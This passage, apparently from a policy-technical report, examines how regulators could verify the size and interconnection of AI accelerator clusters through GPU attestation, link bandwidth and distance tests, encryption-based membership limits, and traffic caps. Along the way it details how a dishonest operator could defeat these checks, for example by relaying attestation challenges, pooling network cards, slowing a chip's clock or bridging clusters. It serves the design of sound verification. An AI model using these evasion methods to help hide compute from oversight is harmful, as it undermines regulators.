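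Other companies have followed with their own verification services. Google Cloud's interface accepts NVIDIA evidence in three forms: for a single GPU, for Protected PCIe, and for a newer type called Multi-GPU Secure Passthrough. For Protected PCIe, it takes one list of GPU reports and another of switch reports. Intel's verification service can also check NVIDIA's GPUs without sending the evidence to NVIDIA for appraisal, but it still gets the reference measurements and the certificates' revocation status from NVIDIA. These services broaden the choice of verifier but do not create a second root of trust. In the uses described here, they appraise NVIDIA hardware, not AMD's GPUs or Google's own accelerators.

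Extending protection to a whole rack required a new CPU. NVIDIA's comparison of its two server CPUs lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace and supported on its successor, Vera. The Grace CPUs in a GB200 rack therefore cannot host the confidential virtual machine to which the other designs assign their GPUs. NVIDIA advertises Vera Rubin NVL72, which uses Vera CPUs, as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data from whoever runs the machine.

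NVIDIA's product page describes "a unified security domain" of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, with up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected system. The support in the Vera CPU is documented in a specification, but the claims about the rack are marketing, at least for a verifier, because they describe what the rack protects without explaining what evidence an outsider receives, whether one report covers all 108 processors, or whether that evidence would reveal a missing GPU.

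In June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches "as a unified trusted system" in the summary of a talk at a confidential computing conference. They listed binding separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks as one of the problems still open across the industry.

### The binding problem

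The binding problem is that valid reports from a set of devices do not show that those devices form one machine. In a relay attack, the operator forwards a challenge meant for one device to another and returns the second device's answer. In a substitution attack, the operator replaces a part that the verifier has approved, or expects to find, with a different one.

Suppose an operator has two Hopper servers. Every device in server A runs approved firmware, but one GPU in server B runs altered firmware that would fail attestation. When the verifier challenges B, the operator forwards that GPU's challenge to a GPU in A. The verifier receives twelve genuine reports with the correct nonces, and if it checks them one by one, B passes.

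The neighbour lists expose this trick. The GPU from A lists A's switches, while B's switches list the GPU that never answered, so both conditions of the topology check fail. But if the operator forwards all twelve challenges to A, the answers will agree, because A is a real server with real links. The check shows that twelve genuine devices are connected to each other, but not that they are in the server the verifier meant to challenge.

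This matters a lot to a customer, whose data might end up in B. A regulator counting chips can handle it more easily by comparing the identities in all the reports it receives. If the operator uses server A to answer for B, A's twelve identities appear twice. But the regulator has to challenge both servers in the same period, or the operator could pass A off as B and then move A's parts into another server before the next inspection.

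Binding is harder in a rack because it has to work at several levels. The six parts of a switch tray have to belong to that tray, the CPUs and GPUs of a compute tray have to belong together, and all the trays have to share one NVLink network. At the switch tray level, a dishonest operator could try to make the management controller forward a challenge to a switch chip in another rack. The signature would still be valid, and the firmware measurements would still match.

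The manufacturer could sign a list of the parts it installed in each machine. This works for a server whose parts never change, but technicians replace trays in racks, and someone trustworthy would have to update the list each time. Alternatively, the CPU could sign the GPU reports it receives, as in designs for servers rented from untrusted operators. Its signature shows which reports arrived together, but does not by itself prove that the GPUs are in the same server. The Hopper approach, in which each device signs a list of its neighbours, is more useful for attesting topology because devices can produce new lists after every repair. A rack would need such lists from all 72 GPUs and every switch chip.

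### What a customer and a regulator need

Most of the Protected PCIe tool's checks serve the customer, who wants to know before sending any data that the GPUs are in a protected mode and that no other tenant shares the switches. The customer has little reason to record which particular chips it was given. A regulator needs those chips' identities and the neighbour lists, but gains nothing from the protected mode, which the operator may want in order to keep the regulator out.

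The regulator also can't assume that the operator is someone else's customer. NVIDIA now offers "Confidential Bare Metal", in which an AI company runs its models on dedicated machines and verifies the machines itself. This protects the company from its infrastructure provider, but a regulator that suspects the company would have to obtain the attestation evidence directly.

Protected PCIe is also poorly suited to attesting a large training cluster. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, without going through the CPU's memory. Large clusters use this feature to exchange data quickly between servers, so requiring Protected PCIe on that release would have slowed the training runs a regulator wants to measure and given the operator a legitimate reason to refuse.

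Signed identities and neighbour lists from GPUs in their normal operating mode would serve a regulator better. NVIDIA may be moving in this direction. Nertney and Gilson describe extending attestation to fleet monitoring and to "out-of-band" collection, which generally means using a management channel separate from the one that carries the workload. The switch trays' management controllers already work this way. An inspector could use such a channel during a training run without taking GPUs away from it, although the operator would still control the network port and the login.

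## Proving that two accelerators share a high-bandwidth link

The neighbour lists in a Hopper server show which devices each GPU reports as its neighbours, but not how it obtained their names. Link attestation would settle this by providing evidence that two named devices share a direct link of at least a stated bandwidth. Producing that evidence requires a test over the link itself.

Whether two GPUs are linked directly depends on the machine. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali et al., 2026) describes both common arrangements. In the Swiss supercomputer Alps, each server has four GPUs, and six NVLink links join every pair directly. In a GB300 NVL72 rack, each GPU has one link to each of 18 switch chips and none to another GPU. The rack therefore has 72 × 18 = 1,296 direct links, all between a GPU and a switch,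 and two GPUs "share a link" only in the sense that a fast path through the switches connects them.

### Signed neighbour exchange

In the simplest test, the two devices, X and Y, identify themselves to each other over the cable. Each has an attestation key and runs firmware that the verifier has already checked. The verifier supplies a fresh nonce.

1. The verifier sends the nonce to both devices.
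2. X signs the nonce together with its own identity and the number of one of its ports, p, and sends the message out of that port only.
3. Y receives the message on its port q, checks the signature, and sends its own signed message back out of q.
4. Both devices sign the record (X, p, Y, q, nonce) and send it to the verifier.

The exchange passes if the verifier receives two valid records that agree on the devices and ports and contain the current nonce. Because every port produces its own record, the verifier can distinguish a GPU with only one working link to a switch from a GPU with all its links working. The device-level neighbour lists on Hopper servers may not show this difference.

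This is a small extension of mutual attestation, in which both ends of a secure channel prove what they are running (*An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, 2022). O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar check in a proposal to cap cluster sizes, where chips validate one another's cryptographic identities before they exchange data. They would prefer to encrypt all traffic between chips, which authenticates the neighbour continuously. For chips without the hardware for this, they propose occasional random challenges, which they expect to be less secure.

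The weakness of the exchange is that its messages are tiny. Suppose the operator plugs X's cable into a box that forwards everything over the internet to another box on Y's port, in another city. Both devices would sign true statements about what arrived at their ports, and the verifier would record a link that does not exist. (Operators can also put false links into a network's own map, without involving the chips.)

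*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays without a clock, using two protected programs on the same machine that derive the same secret key from its hardware. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other decrypts it, so if the operator forwards the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. But two separate accelerators share no such secret unless someone installs one. Recognising the chip by its internal timing, which *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes for relayed location checks, would not help either, because the real accelerator answers in this attack and only the claimed link is false.

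### Delivering a large block on time

A bandwidth challenge works because a relay over a slow network can carry a signature but can't carry gigabytes in milliseconds. Its inputs are the same two devices, a nonce, a block size and a deadline.

1. X draws a secret random seed, starts a timer and sends Y a large block of data that it generates from the seed.
2. Y hashes the data and the nonce as the block arrives, signs the hash and returns it.
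3. X stops the timer, checks the hash, and signs a record with both identities, the ports, the block size, the elapsed time and the nonce.

If the hash is correct and arrives by the deadline, the block size divided by the elapsed time is a lower bound on the bandwidth between the two accelerators. A wrong or late hash fails the test.

Each of an H100's 18 NVLink connections runs at 50 GB/s, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This counts both directions, so the GPU can send 450 GB/s in total. At that rate, sending a 4.5 GB block takes 10 ms. Over a 400 Gbit/s network card, which carries 50 GB/s, it takes 90 ms. In theory, a deadline such as 20 ms would easily distinguish the two links.

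Y must not be able to predict the data or get it early. If Y knew the seed, X could send 32 bytes over any connection and Y could generate the 4.5 GB block itself. If X reused an old block, Y could have kept a copy. If X prepared a new block in memory that the operator can read, the operator could copy it to Y over the ordinary network with a head start of only 90 ms. X therefore has to generate the data while sending it, or keep it somewhere the operator can't reach. The verifier can't supply the data either, because sending 4.5 GB over a 10 Gbit/s internet connection takes 3.6 seconds, and anything shorter that Y could expand into the full block could be sent to Y over any connection.

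### Measured speeds

Real links don't reach their advertised speeds. In *Zero-SM NCCL*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) moved 4 GiB blocks between B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100, using several communication methods. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) covers another NVIDIA library on the same GPU and reports writes to a neighbour's memory separately from reads. In *Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication*, De Sensi, Pichetti and colleagues (2024) measured network speeds on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo while other users' jobs were running.

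| Path | Advertised, one way | Measured | Time for 4.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, B200 (He and colleagues) | 900 GB/s | 658–774 GB/s | 6–7 ms |
| NVLink, B200, reads only (*Demystifying NVSHMEM*) | 900 GB/s | 73 GB/s | 62 ms |
| One 400 Gbit/s card, B200 (He and colleagues) | 50 GB/s | 27–50 GB/s | 90–167 ms |
| Leonardo, servers on one network switch (De Sensi and colleagues) | 50 GB/s | 49 GB/s | 91 ms |
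| Leonardo, servers in different groups of switches (De Sensi and colleagues) | 50 GB/s | 41 GB/s on average, 27 at worst | 110–167 ms |

PCIe is slower still. PCIe 4.0 gives a GPU 32 GB/s each way, so the block would take at least 141 ms to transfer. De Sensi and colleagues found that copying data through the CPU's memory was up to ten times slower than moving it directly between GPUs. This slowdown matters because O'Gara and colleagues list that route as a way around limits on direct links.

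The reads in the second row crossed the same kind of NVLink connection as the writes, but too few ran at once to fill it. A verifier that measured bandwidth this way would reject a genuine link, so the software that runs the challenge has to be fixed in advance and well tuned.

Congestion on the scale-out network mostly widens the gap. On Leonardo, traffic from other jobs halved the speed of one common operation across 1,024 GPUs. Congestion is a problem only for a verifier that wants to confirm a network link, because its deadline would have to allow for the worst case in the table, which is barely half the advertised speed.

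NVLink is also much faster than a network card when traffic passes through NVLink's switches, as all the B200 traffic does. He and colleagues measured between 537 and 746 GB/s in systems of up to 72 GPUs, with every GPU sending to all the others at once. The lowest of these speeds is more than ten times that of a network card.

A link is harder to test while a job is using it. If a training job uses half of an H100's NVLink bandwidth, the block takes 20 ms to transfer instead of 10. If the job uses eight ninths, the test gets 50 GB/s and can't distinguish the link from a network card. The verifier can repeat the test until the link has little other traffic, or require the firmware to give the test priority. Priority slows the job only slightly if the GPU's copy engines move the data, since they don't occupy its processors. In one experiment by He and colleagues, a transfer of this type slowed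 the calculations running beside it by a median of 3.9%, compared with 33% for NVIDIA's older method.

On some systems, the link between two GPUs in the same server can be no faster than a network connection. On LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with AMD chips, the GPUs in a server are joined by one to four links of 50 GB/s each, and De Sensi and colleagues reached about 70% of the nominal speed. A pair with one link would thus get around 35 GB/s, less than a 400 Gbit/s network card delivers between buildings.

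### Many cards serving one pair

An operator could fake the link more effectively than with a slow relay by pooling the network cards of a whole server. Current NVIDIA servers have up to eight 400 Gbit/s cards, or 400 GB/s in total. Suppose X and Y are H100s in different servers. X's seven neighbours could each take part of the block over NVLink and send it through their own cards, and Y's neighbours could pass the parts on to Y. The block would arrive in about 11 ms. If the H100's links reach the same share of their advertised speed as the B200's (73 to 86%), a real NVLink connection needs 12 to 14 ms. The verifier could not then set a deadline that the real link meets and the pooled cards miss.

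Pooling is a bigger problem in rack-scale systems, where the operator can combine the bandwidth of more neighbouring GPUs. Eight Rubin GPUs have a combined scale-out bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, slightly more than the 1.5 that one Rubin GPU can send over NVLink under NVIDIA's recently lowered specification. Under the earlier specification of 1.8, the operator would need nine GPUs to match it. Two racks could pass as one if the verifier tested only one pair at a time.

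The remedy is to test many pairs at once. If all eight H100s in one server send to the eight in the other, the eight network cards must carry eight blocks, and each pair is back to 50 GB/s and 90 ms. For a whole rack, the verifier would have to try different ways of dividing the GPUs into two halves, since it doesn't know where the operator might have hidden the slow boundary.

Passing a test proves only that a path of at least the measured quality existed during the test. The path may run through switches or other equipment that nobody declared. The test also doesn't show whether the operator uses the path for training or connected the cables just for the test, which is a reason to run tests at random times. Failing a test proves even less, because an operator can hide a link by slowing it down on purpose. These tests therefore can't support an operator's claim that its chips aren't connected.

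### Distance bounding

A bandwidth challenge doesn't reveal how far away Y is, since a long fibre can carry data at the same rate as a short one. Distance bounding limits how far away Y can be, since no signal travels faster than light. Brands and Chaum introduced the method in 1994 against relay attacks, according to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026), which applies it to radio devices. Thieves use such attacks to open cars by relaying the signal of a key still in the owner's house.

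A well-known version by Hancke and Kuhn would work as follows between two accelerators:

1. X and Y agree on a secret key, using their attestation keys to sign the exchange. From it, each computes the same two secret strings of N bits.
2. X sends Y a random bit and starts a timer. If the bit is 0, Y immediately answers with the next bit of the first string, and if it is 1, with the next bit of the second.
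3. They repeat this N times. X then signs a record of the answers and how long each took.

The test passes if every answer is correct and arrives within a threshold. A relay can try to save time by guessing the bit and querying the distant Y in advance. The guess is right half the time. Otherwise the relay has to make up the answer, which is correct half the time. Its chance of answering correctly is therefore 3/4 per round, or about one in 100 million over 64 rounds.

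The signing happens before and after the timed rounds because, as *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) explains, the time a chip takes to produce a signature varies too much for a protocol that tolerates errors of only several nanoseconds. The paper also points out that nearness doesn't identify a device. Thousands of other GPUs in a data centre may be just as near, so the secret strings have to come from Y's own key.

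If d is the greatest distance allowed, v the speed of the signal and t the time Y needs to answer, the threshold is

2d/v + t.

A signal travels about 20 cm per nanosecond in cable, so a 100 ns round trip allows at most about 10 m of cable between two accelerators, and less if the responding accelerator takes time to answer. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) cites a purpose-built device that needed about 100 ns to process a challenge, which would leave no time for the signal to travel. Raising the round-trip limit to 200 ns would let that device pass at 10 m, but it would also let a dishonest device that answers instantly pass at 20 m.

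GPUs are much slower than that. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the smallest possible message travels between two GPUs over NVLink. Their figures add up to a round trip of about 2.2 µs, 22 times the budget above. In a rack with two metres of cable, signal travel accounts for only about 20 ns of that. A threshold of 2.3 µs would reject an honest Y that was more than about 10 m farther away than it should be, but an imitation of Y that answered instantly could pass from 230 m away.

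Jitter is another difficulty. *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) gives timings for a circuit board that exchanged short messages with a small NVIDIA computer. When the computer's GPU returned the messages, the median round trip was 6.4 µs, but one in a hundred took 245 µs or more, long enough for a signal to travel through 24 km of cable and back. When the CPU returned them, the median was 2.74 µs and one in a hundred took 3.03 µs or more. *simTPM* (2019), a design for a security chip in phones, has the same difficulty and gives an example with a threshold of 721 µs, which corresponds to a distance of 72 km.

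The verifier can excuse a few slow rounds as jitter, but far fewer than half. Verifiers usually handle jitter by relying on the fastest of many attempts, because an operator can add delay but can't remove it. Ignoring every slow round is unsafe here, because a relay that guesses X's bits in advance can answer quickly and correctly in half the rounds, and the operator can attribute the rest to jitter.

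A short delay is also very weak evidence of high bandwidth. The CPU's 2.74 µs round trip was almost as quick as NVLink between GPUs, but it ran over 10 Gbit/s Ethernet, which has 1/360 of the bandwidth of an H100's NVLink connections. In measurements by He and colleagues, 8-byte messages took 10 to 25 µs over NVLink and 13 to 31 µs between servers, depending mostly on the software. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) reports 16 to 24 µs for a round trip between two H100s with NVIDIA's network libraries.

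A verifier that needs to check both distance and bandwidth has to test them on the same path. Otherwise, the operator could pass the distance test over a short, slow cable and the bandwidth challenge over a long, fast one. X could prevent this by mixing the timed bits into the large block. Distance bounding suits a rule that defines a cluster by physical site, though with current GPUs it could at best distinguish a hall from a campus. If a regulator defines a cluster by its bandwidth instead, two buildings with enough fibre between them count as linked, and distance bounding would wrongly exclude them.

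### Honest firmware or a trusted clock

All three tests work only if the devices follow the protocol. With altered firmware, X could sign a neighbour record for a port it never used. In a bandwidth challenge, a dishonest X could give Y the seed, or a dishonest Y could have a GPU next to X receive the block and send Y the hash to sign. In distance bounding, Y could give its secret strings to an accomplice near X. Attesting the firmware first prevents these attacks only if the attestation itself is secure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack on attestation, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature.

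Even trustworthy firmware will mistime a transfer if the chip's clock is wrong. A chip's timer usually counts pulses from an oscillator on the circuit board, and the operator owns the board. An operator who installs an oscillator that runs at a ninth of the proper speed can make a 90 ms transfer appear to take 10 ms.

The verifier can time the bandwidth challenge with its own clock. Internet delays vary by tens of milliseconds, which would swamp a 10 ms test, but X can send 100 times as much data while Y hashes and discards it. Sending 450 GB takes one second over an H100's NVLink connections and nine seconds over a network card, so a verifier on another continent can tell them apart. This solves only the clock problem, since X still has to keep the seed secret. Distance bounding can't use the same method because the time differences it measures are far smaller than the variation in internet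 delays.

Petrie and Aarne propose a separate processor, open to inspection by all parties, that sits in the accelerator's data path and keeps accurate time. If one of these processors at each end of the link generated the unpredictable data, timed its transfer and signed the result, the verifier would not have to trust the accelerators. A clock that only timed messages generated elsewhere would not be enough, because it couldn't detect whether both ends had produced the data from a shared seed.

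They suggest that the quickest way to build a trusted clock may be to modify the network card, perhaps without the chip designer's help. That would cover the scale-out network, but NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, so its clock would have to go into the accelerator or the switch. For changes built into accelerators, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that chips with the new hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

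## Using encryption keys to fix and limit who can join

Link tests can't show where a cluster ends, because they can't prove that a connection is missing. Encryption can help. If every accelerator encrypts the data it sends, an extra chip that the operator plugs into the network can't read that data without the right keys. A record of which chips received which keys therefore lists the chips that can take part, and whoever hands out the keys can limit that list.

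Encryption keys can fix or limit which devices can join a cluster only if the operator can't access the keys. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the keys stay in the guarantee processor, an inspectable processor in each accelerator's data path that encrypts outgoing data and decrypts incoming data. A secure enclosure around the hardware either leaves evidence of tampering or permanently disables the accelerator during the attempt.

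### Forming an encrypted cluster

The design combines two types of encryption. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only that device can decrypt it, using a private key that never leaves it. This is too slow for bulk data. In symmetric encryption, sender and recipient use the same secret key, which is fast, but the key has to reach both of them safely. Petrie and Aarne use public-key encryption to distribute symmetric keys, in seven steps:

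1. The operator declares a graph of which devices will send data to which others, with a unique identity for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor extracts from the graph the list of devices it has to send data to.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an outside governance system that approves the request or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
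5. It encrypts the session key separately with each recipient's public key (cryptographers call this wrapping) and sends out the wrapped keys.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys of the devices that will send data to it. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with them.
7. It loads those session keys into the circuit that decrypts its incoming data.

The cipher is AES-GCM, a widely used standard that also attaches a short authentication tag to each message. The recipient recomputes the tag with the session key, so data altered or forged without the key fails the check.

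Suppose the declared graph contains GPUs A, B and C, and the operator connects a fourth GPU, D, to the same switch. D can record everything that A sends, but it can't decrypt it because it has no wrapped copy of A's session key. It can't send anything useful either, because B and C have not loaded a key for D.

The declared graph shows which GPUs are permitted to exchange data, not how they are physically connected. Two GPUs that hold each other's keys may be in different cities. Keys therefore help verify claims about which GPUs are in the cluster and how many there are, but verifying the bandwidth claim still requires testing the link.

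### Approval from outside or a table inside

If the guarantee processors must request approval in step 3, a record of the configuration exists outside the cluster before any work starts. The governance system receives each device's list of recipients and can approve the lists, refuse them, or attach limits on bandwidth and time. A regulator could count the distinct identities in the lists.

Unlike signed reports, giving encryption keys only to approved chips can support the claim that a cluster has *at most* N chips, because a chip that never asks for approval gets no keys. This requires that every fast chip the operator owns has a guarantee processor, that the processor refuses fast traffic without valid encryption, and that no member passes decrypted data to an outsider. Older chips lack this processor, so an operator could still build a separate cluster from them. The evidence that there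 are *at least* N chips is weaker, because a chip can receive keys and then do nothing.

With the local table, the processors enforce the same declared graph, but nobody outside receives a copy. A regulator could later request a signed copy of each processor's list. If the operator withheld one processor's list, that processor would still appear in the lists of the processors that send to it. But if the operator never mentioned a group of processors that exchange data only among themselves, no other list would contain them.

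Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer to supply the table in most cases. For agreements between rival states, they suggest that each party monitoring the chips' production publish its own table so that others can compare them. Otherwise, whoever controlled the only table could add a public key that belongs to no chip, and anyone with the matching private key could then receive session keys.

If clusters need approval, an outage at the governance system could stop new ones from forming, and approval requests would reveal how each company arranges its machines. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) promised in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the interim report that preceded the 2025 design, that devices would never send information out without their owner's permission and review, and that they could run with no outside network connection. An owner could carry approval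 requests out of a disconnected data centre by hand, but would have to do so each time the declared graph changed.

### One key for each sender

Petrie and Aarne give each sender a single session key instead of one for every pair of devices, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips at once. With a key for each pair, a GPU sending a block to the other 71 in its rack would have to encrypt and transmit 71 different versions, instead of encrypting the block once. NVIDIA's NVLink switch chips have engines that speed up such one-to-many transfers, but these help only if all the recipients can decrypt the same version.

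The drawback is that every recipient now has the sender's key, and anyone with that key can produce messages with valid tags. An attacker who extracts one node's keys can read everything that the node's sources send, including messages meant for other recipients, and can forge messages from those sources. In a cluster where every device sends to every other, one compromised node exposes all the traffic.

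For a cloud customer, extraction of the keys would be a leak. A regulator has to worry that the operator will extract them and load them into an undisclosed accelerator. The extra chip could then read the cluster's traffic and insert its own results under another chip's identity, without changing the list of approved members.

To expose forgeries, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of the data it has sent. Other devices don't have that key, so if a recipient had accepted forged data, its own hash would not match the next signed one. Lost packets complicate this check, because the sender and recipient may then compute different hashes even when no data was forged. Signatures also don't stop a chip with stolen encryption keys from reading the data.

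Switches that compute on the data need keys, because they have to decrypt it first. In training, GPUs constantly add up one another's results, and NVLink switches can do the addition themselves through SHARP, NVIDIA's protocol for computing inside the network. Petrie and Aarne would therefore make each such switch a full node of the encrypted cluster, which decrypts the incoming data, adds it up and encrypts the total. In an NVL72 rack, each switch chip would hold the session keys of all 72 GPUs, so compromising one switch would be at least as damaging as compromising a GPU. A verifier would have to attest the switches too, but not count them as accelerators.

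### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 as though the GPU did the encryption with its own arithmetic units. They put AES-GCM at roughly 75 operations per byte, about 50 for encryption and 25 for the tag. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the share of its computing power is

bandwidth × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15).

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
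|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |

The PCIe line in their report mistakenly lists the memory's 3,000 GB/s. Their 0.5% result comes from using the 128 GB/s they state for PCIe elsewhere. These are order-of-magnitude figures. Petrie and colleagues had already arrived at 3% for NVLink in 2024, but with 60 operations per byte and no authentication.

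NVLink has become much faster since the H100. Encrypting the 3.6 terabytes per second that Converge Digest lists for a Rubin GPU would take 2.7 × 10^14 operations per second at the same rate, or about 14% of an H100's computing power. At NVIDIA's lowered figure of 3 terabytes per second, it would take about 11%. The share of a Rubin GPU's computing power would be smaller because Rubin has more of it. Manufacturers avoid using this computing power by building dedicated encryption circuits. The H100 already had them for PCIe, and O'Gara and colleagues expected them to be added for NVLink because confidential computing across several GPUs would need them. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at or near full speed. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin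 NVL72 encrypts every bus in the rack. For the scale-out network, Petrie and Aarne note that network cards with built-in encryption reach 800 Gbit/s.

The circuits for steps 4 and 7 are therefore on the market, but an owner can leave the encryption off. To limit membership, the firmware would have to block unencrypted fast traffic even when the owner wants to send it, and accept keys only for approved devices.

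The work of distributing keys grows with the square of the number of nodes. If each of N nodes sends to all the others, each wraps its session key N − 1 times, making N(N − 1) wrapped keys in total, or about 100 million for 10,000 nodes. Each of those 10,000 nodes would wrap 9,999 keys and unwrap another 9,999, so if each operation took a millisecond, forming the cluster would take about 20 seconds.

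Adding a device to such a cluster takes only about 20,000 new wrapped keys. But removing one and locking it out takes almost as many as setting up the whole cluster again, because the removed device has every sender's session key, so all of those keys have to change.

Few workloads need direct communication between all pairs, though. If the 10,000 GPUs filled 139 racks, and each exchanged data only with the 71 others in its rack and one GPU in each other rack, each would wrap 209 keys, for a total of about 2.1 million. Petrie and Aarne add that routing approvals through a central service would reduce the public-key work. Presumably, a node could check one signed certificate for its whole list instead of one for each device. The service could save more work by also distributing the session keys, but then it could decrypt the cluster's traffic, which AI companies would not accept.

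### The fixed set

The simplest way to limit membership is to fix it permanently. In January 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed this approach, called a fixed set, in a RAND working paper on technical features that might exempt chips from export controls. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as a pod of chips, each authorised in advance to connect only to the others in the pod. A hardware root of trust protects the pod. The chips test for changes, such as altered firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find one.

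The pod also needs a limit on traffic to the outside. Scher and Thiergart aim to make a large training run take about 100 times as long as it would on a fast network. In the two-building example, the model with 400 billion parameters has an update of 6.4 terabits, and each step takes ten seconds. If pods exchange an update after every step, a limit of about 6.5 Gbit/s makes the run 100 times slower. If they exchange one every 100 steps, the limit has to be about 65 Mbit/s for the same slowdown.

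Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested far lower limits on two servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, joined by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet. Ordinary training of small language models sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Generating text used about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. Training with a low-communication method that exchanged updates only every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. Every training run exceeded their proposed limit of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second, and all inference stayed below it.

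At 8 Mbit/s, sending the 400-billion-parameter model's update takes nine days, so a run that exchanges updates every 500 steps takes about 160 times as long. Compressing the update to a quarter of its size cuts this to about 40 times as long, which still misses Scher and Thiergart's goal. The limit can't fall much further, because serving users needs some bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU system serving DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, needs up to 1.4 megabytes per second, which already exceeds the limit they chose for their small servers.

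Loading a model is also a problem, because a 400-billion-parameter model is as large as its update and takes nine days to reach the pod at 1 megabyte per second. An exception that speeds up loading could also let in an update from another pod. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading only requires incoming data, whereas pods that train together must also send updates out. Scher and Thiergart want separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, and a strict outgoing limit would solve most of this problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest first loading the model onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check it before passing it on.

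Their prototype provides evidence only about traffic. It uses no keys and does not establish which chips are in the set. They call its monitoring software, which runs on the operator's machines, trivially spoofable. They cite a 2026 prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth for each server tray with DPUs, network cards that have their own processors. This at least moves the limit off the server's main CPU.

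One objection to permanently fixing the set of chips is that chips break and need replacing. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether a pod's list of permitted chips can be securely updated to let a replacement join.

### The adjustable cap

O'Gara and colleagues propose an adjustable cap as the looser alternative. A chip may connect to any others whose cryptographic identities it can validate, up to a maximum number that only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change. Each chip checks the cap periodically and restricts or shuts down its connections if the authority has lowered it.

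O'Gara and colleagues first describe a limit on the total number of interconnected chips, but their technical description instead limits how many chips each chip can communicate with. A per-chip limit does not restrict the size of the cluster. With a limit of 100, a GPU could connect to the 71 others in its rack and 29 elsewhere. Those 29 could connect to further racks, and so on, without any chip exceeding its limit.

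Petrie and colleagues sketch a rule, based on the fixed set, that makes the chips use one closed list. By default, a chip communicates with others only at very low bandwidth. To build a cluster, the owner asks a group of chips to form one, and the chips verify that they all have the same list of members. They add up the members' computing speeds and open fast connections only if the total is below a threshold. Traffic to any chip outside the list stays slow, so no chain can form. This is close to the graph definition of a cluster, except that the chips enforce it.

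Petrie and colleagues would exempt clusters below the threshold from all other rules, which would protect small users from excessive monitoring. They would choose the threshold so that combining many exempt clusters for a dangerous training run is infeasible, with a margin for improvements in algorithms. They also allow for fast backups that only the same cluster can decrypt, and for averaging the limit on outside communication over several days so that data can move quickly when a job starts or ends. Chips would have to erase their memory before joining another group, because otherwise the owner could carry data between clusters by regrouping the chips.

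O'Gara and colleagues list forged instructions to raise the cap among the likely attacks, and do not settle whether the cap can be adjusted remotely and still be secure against even moderately resourced actors. Petrie and colleagues would require a minimum number of authorised parties to sign changes to their processor's rules, so neither the operator nor any single government could raise or lower a limit alone.

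### Side paths and bridges

Limits on NVLink don't cover data that leaves through PCIe to the server's CPU and then to other machines. O'Gara and colleagues expect this path to reduce performance and suggest that increasing PCIe's latency could further discourage its use. But extra latency would do little to hinder training that exchanges large updates infrequently, since even a one-second delay is negligible when a transfer takes minutes. Limiting PCIe bandwidth would be more effective, and the guarantee processor in Petrie and Aarne's design can do this because the accelerator's PCIe traffic also passes through it.

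The limit has to apply to the pod as a whole. If 128 chips share 8 Mbit/s, each gets only 62.5 kbit/s on average. If each chip had its own 8 Mbit/s limit, the pod could send about 1 Gbit/s. The processors therefore have to keep a shared count of outgoing data or send it all through one exit.

The bridging objection is harder to answer. O'Gara and colleagues point out that nominally separate clusters can each train a copy of the model and combine the results. A few compromised devices could carry the averaged updates between clusters while the rest obeyed every rule. Most other on-chip mechanisms would force a cheater to compromise every device, so where tampering is possible but expensive, bridging could make evasion much cheaper.

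This also weakens inspections. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification because it would expose tampering with a *large* number of devices. If inspectors examine 100 accelerators at random in a cluster of 10,000, they are almost certain to find an altered one if the operator has altered 1,000, but have only about a 10% chance if it has altered ten. Inspectors would do better if each group of chips could reach the outside only through a few designated devices, because they could then examine all of those devices and sample the rest.

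## Forged links in automatic topology discovery

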